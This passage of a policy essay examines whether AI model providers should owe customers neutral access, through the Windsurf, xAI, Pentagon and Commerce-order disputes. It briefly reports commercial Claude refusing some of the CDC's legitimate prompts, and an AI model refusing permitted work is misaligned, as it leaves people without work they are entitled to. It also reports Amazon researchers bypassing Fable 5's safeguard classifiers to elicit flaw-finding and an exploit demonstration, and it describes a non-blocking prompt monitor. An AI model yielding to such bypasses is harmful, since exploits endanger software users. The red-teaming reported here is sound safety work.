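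Lawmakers could remove this penalty by extending the idea behind Section 230's second clause to inference. A host that added a blocking filter in good faith would be no more liable for a harmful answer the filter missed than a host with no filter. It would still be liable for false claims about how well the filter worked, since app makers might rely on them. This rule is compatible with faithful serving, which already requires the host to disclose the filter.

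Such a rule would let hosts take precautions without risking liability for doing so, but it would not require them to take any. A requirement modeled on AB 621 could oblige a host to act within a fixed time after receiving specific evidence of serious harm, without making it inspect everything. Notices can be wrong or malicious, so the customer would need a chance to answer them.

Notice works best for public material. The women in a deepfake may find the site and complain to its host, but only the health app and its users see its answers, and an injured user may not know which company ran the model. For notice to work in such cases, app makers would have to tell users who their host is and pass on reports of serious injuries to that host.

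If a legislature required hosts to serve every lawful use, it would also have to give them something close to a telegraph company's immunity, since it would be unfair to punish a host for harm caused by a customer it could not refuse. Victims would then depend on the app maker and the model's developer for compensation. The legislature could require app makers in fields such as medicine to carry insurance so that injured users could still be compensated.

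## Anthropic and Windsurf: the case for equal access to models

A law could require providers to treat similar customers alike without making them serve every lawful use. Under this narrower duty, a provider could still turn away whole categories of risky business, so it would have less need for a telegraph company's immunity. The Vanderbilt report *AI Neutrality* bases its case for such a law on a June 2025 dispute in which Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI would buy it.

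### Windsurf loses Claude and gets it back

Windsurf sells a program that writes and edits software using AI models, most of them made by other companies. By default it used a model based on Claude, although Anthropic sold a competing tool, Claude Code. By April 2025 Windsurf was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for about $3 billion. The press reported on 5 May that the two companies had reached a deal.

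About four weeks later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for three Claude models. *AI Neutrality* puts the notice at five days; Windsurf's own post, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), says less than a week. Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other inference providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It removed direct access to these models for free and trial users, warned of temporary capacity problems, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Anyone with their own Anthropic account could still connect it to Windsurf and pay Anthropic directly. Some users left for competitors.

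Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told a conference on 5 June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve what it had for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

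OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, another coding company, announced on 14 July that it would buy the rest. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model they could previously use only through their own Anthropic accounts.

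The timing suggests that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than the shortage of computing power. It doesn't prove this, because Anthropic was adding capacity that summer. Windsurf survived, but other start-ups learned that Anthropic might cut them off too if they became competitors or a competitor bought them.

### Cursor's customer and Cursor's owner

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code while testing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

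In January 2026 Anthropic went further and blocked a customer of one of its customers. Staff at xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor, a popular coding editor. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told them that Cursor had called this a new policy Anthropic was enforcing against all its major competitors. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that Wu expected xAI to become less productive, but also said the block would push it to develop its own coding models.

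WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) later reported an allegation that xAI had spent months training coding models on Claude's answers before the block. If true, xAI had broken a rule that Anthropic could fairly enforce. But a policy against all major competitors would have blocked xAI even if it had followed that rule.

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI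 gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply future models in the meantime, including its forthcoming Astra.

Anthropic instead promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. It gave no reason, but State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) points out that Claude was the most heavily used model family in Cursor and that Anthropic had been renting computing power from SpaceX since May. Anthropic had dropped Windsurf when a rival was only expected to buy it, yet it expanded its service to Cursor after a rival had bought it. A start-up would struggle to predict from these decisions how Anthropic would treat it.

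OpenAI let its November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. On 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use OpenAI's models and their outputs. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) adds that more developers and businesses will get access to Astra. OpenAI had presented its decision to cut Cursor off as a matter of trust, but it found conditions under which it didn't need to refuse access.

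### Are models a utility?

The case for a legal duty depends partly on how few suppliers there are. *AI Neutrality* takes its figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. By Menlo's count, Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The three largest models had 86% of the coding market. Total spending is less certain. *AI Neutrality* puts it at $37 billion for 2025, but a footnote based on an earlier Menlo report gives $8.4 billion for the first quarter, and the two figures are hard to reconcile given Menlo's changing definitions of the market.

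American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The four shares give 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834, and the agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023, which suggests that many customers changed suppliers within two years. *AI Neutrality* argues that a series of temporary monopolies can still do harm. A developer that leads for only a few months after releasing a model may have time to ruin a start-up that depends on it.

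Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Tejas Narechania have argued for applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI. This body of law covers businesses such as railways and electricity companies, which provide something many others need and tend towards monopoly. A second electricity company, for example, would have to build a second set of wires, while the first could add another house cheaply. Models similarly cost a great deal to train and much less to run for one more customer.

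This argument is stronger for training than for inference. Every answer uses processors, and Anthropic ran short of them because serving another customer has a real cost. Several companies also sell capable models, whereas most houses have only one set of electricity wires. Utility regulation often includes price controls and a duty to serve everyone, and those rules would be hard to justify in a market where the leader changed in two years. A ban on favouritism needs less justification because it leaves providers free to set prices, as long as they offer similar customers the same ones.

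### What the Vanderbilt statute would require

The model statute in *AI Neutrality* borrows its main rule from the Communications Act of 1934. The rule would bar providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, reliability, usage limits or access to particular versions of a model. A provider could still charge more for faster service if similar customers could buy it on the same terms.

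The statute would also ban several specific practices:

- selling access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model does not need
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app

Affiliated companies include those a provider owns, invests in or partners with. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, so OpenAI would not be allowed to put Harvey ahead of other legal start-ups. Such favoritism is a realistic concern, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that one large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for its best chips in order to serve a partner that develops models.

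The ban on bundles is too broad because it covers optional bundles as well as compulsory ones. Google might not be able to sell a subscription that combines Gemini with extra storage, even if it also sold the two separately.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their rules for who gets priority. Customers could then see whether a competitor was getting a secret discount. But the statute sets no minimum notice period, so a provider could still cut off a customer with five days' warning. European law has a similar gap. The EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

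The proposal does not specify who would enforce it. Congress could assign enforcement to the FTC, the telecommunications regulator or a new agency, and could also let states and injured companies sue.

### A narrower version with audits

Besanson and Celani propose a duty they call Neutral Inference, which would apply only to providers that other businesses both depend on and compete with. A business counts as dependent if it could not replace the service without costly engineering work or a loss of quality. Windsurf clearly competed with Anthropic, but whether it depended on Claude is debatable, since it called Gemini a strong alternative but still lost users.

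A provider covered by the duty would have to give outside customers service as good as its own products get, allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would also have to offer similar customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with a quick way to settle disputes. If an audit found discrimination, regulators could order temporary measures and impose fines based on the provider's revenue from inference.

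The proposal also covers a problem that the Vanderbilt statute does not mention. An AI agent asked to book a hotel may choose between several booking services, and the company that runs the agent could steer it towards a partner. A booking service could lose a lot of business this way without being a customer of the model's provider. Besanson and Celani would require records of which services were available, which one the model chose and whether a commercial deal influenced the choice.

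Neutral Inference is better at catching hidden favouritism, while the Vanderbilt statute would be simpler to apply to an open refusal like the one Windsurf faced. Anthropic's withdrawal of the models was obvious without measuring delays. Besanson and Celani would also exempt small providers, which the Vanderbilt statute does not do.

### Five refusals under the statute

| Customer refused | Likely result | Reason |
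|---|---|---|
| Coding company that a rival developer plans to buy | Probably illegal | Other coding companies still get access |
| Lawful adult app | Legal if the provider refuses all such apps | The statute does not require providers to serve every use |
| Lawful weapons maker | Depends on which other weapons makers the provider serves | A difference in treatment needs a reasonable basis |
| Fraud ring | Legal | It is not in a similar position to honest customers |
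| Company controlled by a foreign adversary | Legal | The statute has a specific exception |

*AI Neutrality* states that its rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is probably right, but the statute never defines "similarly situated". Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI differs from other coding companies because it might pass on what it learns about Claude. A court would have to decide whether a likely change of owner justifies refusing service, or whether Anthropic must wait until the customer misuses the model.

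xAI's case is harder. A rule against training rival models on Claude's answers could be reasonable if Anthropic enforced it against every outside customer. A rule against building any competing product is much more suspect, because Anthropic sells so many products that almost any successful software company might eventually compete with it.

A provider could refuse the adult app because of its content, but not to protect its own adult app. Likewise, it could refuse all weapons makers, or serve only those that accept human control of their weapons, but it could not reserve its model for one it had invested in. The statute therefore offers little help to a customer that wants a provider to lift a restriction that applies to every customer, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses.

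The exception for fraud contains a drafting mistake. Read literally, it means that nothing in the statute requires a provider to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. It should mean that nothing prevents a provider from doing so, as the rest of *AI Neutrality* makes clear. A provider could refuse the fraud ring even without this exception, since refusing criminals is not unreasonable discrimination.

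Under the foreign adversary exception, by contrast, the provider would not need to show any danger. The exception uses the definition in the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, which covers companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and companies in which people or businesses from those countries own at least 20%. Because the exception allows a refusal but does not require one, a provider might serve a Chinese-owned partner and turn away the partner's Chinese-owned competitor, which is the sort of favouritism the statute should prevent.

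### Dangerous research, own products and open models

The statute would let a provider ban a dangerous use for everyone, check customers' identities, limit how fast a suspicious account can send requests and suspend accounts that break the rules. It is less clear about lawful work that could be dangerous. A vaccine laboratory and an unknown new company might ask the same question about a virus, and neither would be doing anything fraudulent or illegal. A provider that answered only the laboratory would have to show that it had reasonable grounds. Published criteria, such as a biosafety licence and a named supervisor, would make that much easier.

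A larger gap concerns a provider's own products. *AI Neutrality* says that equal treatment should extend to the provider's own uses of its model, but the statute refers to customers that the provider owns or operates. A subsidiary fits that description, but Claude Code may not, because it is one of Anthropic's products and does not buy Claude from anyone.

Anthropic's treatment of outside coding tools in January 2026 shows why the statute's wording matters. Customers could use Claude Code on a flat-rate plan costing up to $200 a month. Other tools, including OpenCode, had been imitating Claude Code to use the same plans, and Anthropic blocked them. Their users then had to pay Anthropic by the token. VentureBeat reported one user's estimate that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 that way. Anthropic said the outside tools caused faults it could not diagnose. That may justify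 blocking a tool that disguises itself, but it does not explain why users of an openly identified tool should have to pay several times as much. If the statute does not cover this difference in price, a developer could undercut its competitors without refusing to serve any of them.

The statute's definition of a provider, by contrast, is too broad. A provider is anyone who uses interstate or foreign communications to offer a "foundation model". The statute defines such a model as a component that uses AI techniques to produce outputs from inputs. It does not require the company to have trained the model, and it sets no minimum size. It would therefore cover Together AI and Fireworks AI when they serve open-weight models, and it might also cover a two-person company that sells a spam filter.

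*AI Neutrality* focuses on closed models. The duty would achieve less for open-weight models, since a customer refused by one host can usually switch to another. A company that only rents out processors does not offer a model and would probably fall outside the definition, even if it controlled more computing power than any of the hosts.

### Objections and replies

Competition between developers already gives customers some protection. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models from several companies. When Anthropic blocked OpenCode from its flat-rate plans, OpenCode's creator announced he was working with OpenAI to let customers use their OpenAI subscriptions in the tool. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, so losing them would have done limited damage while Cursor still had Claude. But Windsurf lost users within days when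 it lost direct access to Claude, and rival developers may all have the same reason to refuse a customer that competes with them. This supports applying the duty only to models that customers cannot easily replace, as Besanson and Celani suggest.

Scarce capacity is a real constraint, and no law could have given Anthropic more processors. Its chief executive said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. But a provider can ration fairly by reducing every customer's limit by the same proportion, or by charging everyone more at busy times. Anthropic instead withdrew nearly all of one customer's direct capacity for three models. Under fair rationing, providers might have to slow their own products along with everyone else's. Auditors should also accept that a provider's own product may be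 faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same building as the model.

Companies are normally free to choose their partners, and American antitrust law rarely interferes. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to make a telephone company share its network with competitors beyond what telecommunications law already required. OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX was also based on past conduct. A duty of equal treatment can allow for this by letting a provider treat a customer that has broken its contract differently from one that has kept it. But the provider should have to identify the breach and consider whether monitoring or tighter terms would be enough. OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on such terms in just over three months.

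A provider could also use safety as a pretext. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building advanced AI. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic originally made the model less effective without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. There is a serious safety reason to slow down AI that helps build more powerful AI, but the limits also hinder Anthropic's competitors. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the company with the best model should stop using it to build advanced AI and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026).

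Howard's proposal is a poor safety policy because it would give the most dangerous capability to the largest number of people. But it suggests a useful test. A developer that says a use is too dangerous for outsiders should explain what precautions make the same use safe for its own staff. An outside laboratory that takes those precautions would have a strong claim to equal access. The statute's publication duties would help expose hidden limits, but an auditor would still need to check whether the developer follows its own rules.

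Neutrality rules could also entrench the largest companies. Anthropic and Google can afford lawyers to defend every difference in price, while a small host might stop offering discounts. Guaranteed access could weaken the incentive to build alternatives, as Wu's reaction to losing Claude suggests. The rule would also benefit companies that are not vulnerable start-ups, since it would protect SpaceX's $60 billion coding editor as well as a new competitor to it.

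Applying the law only to companies above a minimum size would remove most of the burden on small hosts, and the regulator could exempt any model that has close substitutes. The law could also require developers to serve rival applications but let them refuse to help train rival models. Under those terms, xAI would still have had a reason to develop its own models, and Windsurf could have kept Claude no matter who bought the company.

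## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a customer demands all lawful uses

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The government then declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the declaration in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

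The department demanded neutrality about uses as a buyer, and only for itself and its contractors. Anthropic could have kept refusing the same uses to everyone else, whereas a regulator that imposed neutrality would protect every customer. Most buyers who dislike a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere, but the department could also invoke national security laws against Anthropic.

### Two exclusions that Anthropic could not enforce

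American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but had always contained the two exclusions.

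That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exclusion for autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He defended the exclusion for surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

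The exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored them for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic therefore relied on the department to follow the contract, and had little more control over Claude's use on the military's systems than the developer of an open-weight model has over someone who downloads it.

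The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the exclusions would have had little practical effect on the department. It was objecting to a supplier's right to set them at all.

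### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He also threatened to do almost the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

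The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the department and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

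The legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each based on a different law. One law, Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the department exclude suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage its sensitive computer systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and said he thought they were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat.

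### Could Anthropic disable a deployed model?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

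Lin found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared. Once the department or its contractor installs a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this, but its lawyers argued that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes. Anthropic has much more control over its commercial service, where a US order in June took two of its models offline.

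The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, took this risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He had a point, because even if nobody can tamper with the current model, a military that wants up-to-date models depends on the developer for the next one, and testing can reduce that risk but not remove it.

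But this risk comes with every developer's models. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It argued that Anthropic was different because the company could not be trusted. This is a strange conclusion to draw from an open refusal, because a company planning to sabotage its customer would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

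A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave the government a better example. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Nobody suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident shows that a developer's safety training can stop a government agency from doing legitimate work, even when the developer wants to help.

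### What the courts held

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation, but she did not require the department to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

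Lin made her ruling final on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| What counts as a risk? | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
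| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns covert, hostile acts | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | Upheld the designation |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on that point. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She also noted that the department had worked happily under the same exclusions for two years. Katsas relied on Anthropic's refusal to sign. Hegseth's threat to impose the designation unless Anthropic signed supports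 Katsas's view. But a refused military contract does not explain why Trump also banned Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with defence. Only Lin had that ban before her, which may partly explain why she and the D.C. Circuit saw the dispute so differently.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government may choose another supplier. Whether the government may also punish a supplier for its usage terms depends on the punishment. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can exclude a company from its supply chain for refusing a term it considers essential, even if the company is honest and means well. Exclusion goes further than declining to buy, because it also stops other contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. But the government conceded before Lin that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit did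 not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. It also did not decide whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, because Hegseth never carried out that threat.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. She argued that the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If refusing a term can lead to a designation, every inference provider that sells to the government has to weigh its whole defence business, including its sales through other contractors, before it refuses a single use.

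On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law, whatever happens to Lin's ruling.

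### Resellers, customers and rivals

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all resell Claude and do business with the military, so Hegseth's boycott would have forced each of them to choose between the two. Microsoft said in March that it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the department, and Google and Amazon took similar positions. In effect, they followed the formal letters, which covered only the department's own supply chain, rather than Hegseth's much broader post.

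Amazon dropped WikiLeaks in 2010 soon after a senator's staff asked about it, but kept selling Claude even after a cabinet secretary publicly ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. WikiLeaks was a small customer with many enemies, while Amazon's own customers wanted Claude. The letters also gave the resellers a legal limit to cite, which Amazon did not have in 2010.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An order with no legal basis can therefore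 do serious damage before a court strikes it down, and a small host would have found it much harder to survive the wait.

Rival developers were more willing to accept the department's terms. xAI had agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard before Anthropic's deadline. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement that it said included safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

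The government was soon dealing with Anthropic again. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It also suggests that the department's other suppliers could not fully replace Anthropic.

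### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, the military's powers would depend on which contracts it had happened to sign. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Katsas similarly worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

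Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them whenever it needed an exception to a red line. If so, that was a bad idea, because no commander should have to call a software company during an attack. But an exclusion agreed in advance does not require a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms.

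Anthropic replies that the law can be years behind the technology. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements because learning much from them once took many analysts. A model could do the same work for millions of people at once, so "all lawful uses" would include a practice that Congress had never considered. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and people generally accept that an engineer can refuse to supply a part for a load the part was not built to carry.

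The engineer's argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is partly a technical question, so the two sides could agree on tests and lift the exclusion if a later model passed them. The surveillance exclusion is mostly a judgment about what the law ought to forbid. Anthropic has no special authority on that, but like anyone else it is free not to take part, and the people it was trying to protect were not represented in the negotiations.

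That freedom is compatible with elected control of the military as long as the government has other suppliers. Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help the department leave, and at least two competitors were willing to take its place. The department could still do anything the law allowed, though without Claude. The democratic argument against refusal would be much stronger if every capable developer refused the same use, because a few companies would then be making military policy. But if the government can make refusal ruinous, developers will stop refusing, and the only limits left will be laws that may not yet cover what the models can do.

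A contract could meet the department's legitimate concerns without an all-lawful-uses clause. The developer could promise never to alter an installed model and to disclose any new restriction before the department adopts the next version. It could also guarantee support for a fixed period after either side ends the agreement, so that a disagreement over terms wouldn't interrupt an operation. The department would know what it was buying, and could buy from someone else if it found the exclusions unacceptable.

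## The US order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic could shut down its commercial models everywhere at once, unlike the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

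### A letter on a Friday evening

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and applied "until further notice". International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. The programmer Willison (2026), who sent Fable 5 a message every minute that evening, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

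Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to block chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One concerns military intelligence agencies in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The military intelligence provision is an odd basis for the order, because the order also barred Canadians and Germans.

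It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. The user receives an answer but not the model's parameters or code. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

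The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might fall under it. But this argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every answer.

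### Amazon's report and the two accounts

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, found a way around some of the safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fortune's source said nobody had told Anthropic of a national security threat before the order. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5. So Anthropic probably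 knew officials were unhappy, even if it did not expect an order.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. Its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, so bypassing them doesn't necessarily give anyone a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration.

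These are Anthropic's own tests, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to dispute them. The government still had reason to worry about a better bypass. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of those skills.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the department's assessments. Anthropic says researchers there agreed that both the original safeguards and the new ones were extraordinarily strong.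 Officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for such a capable model, but they have not published their reasons.

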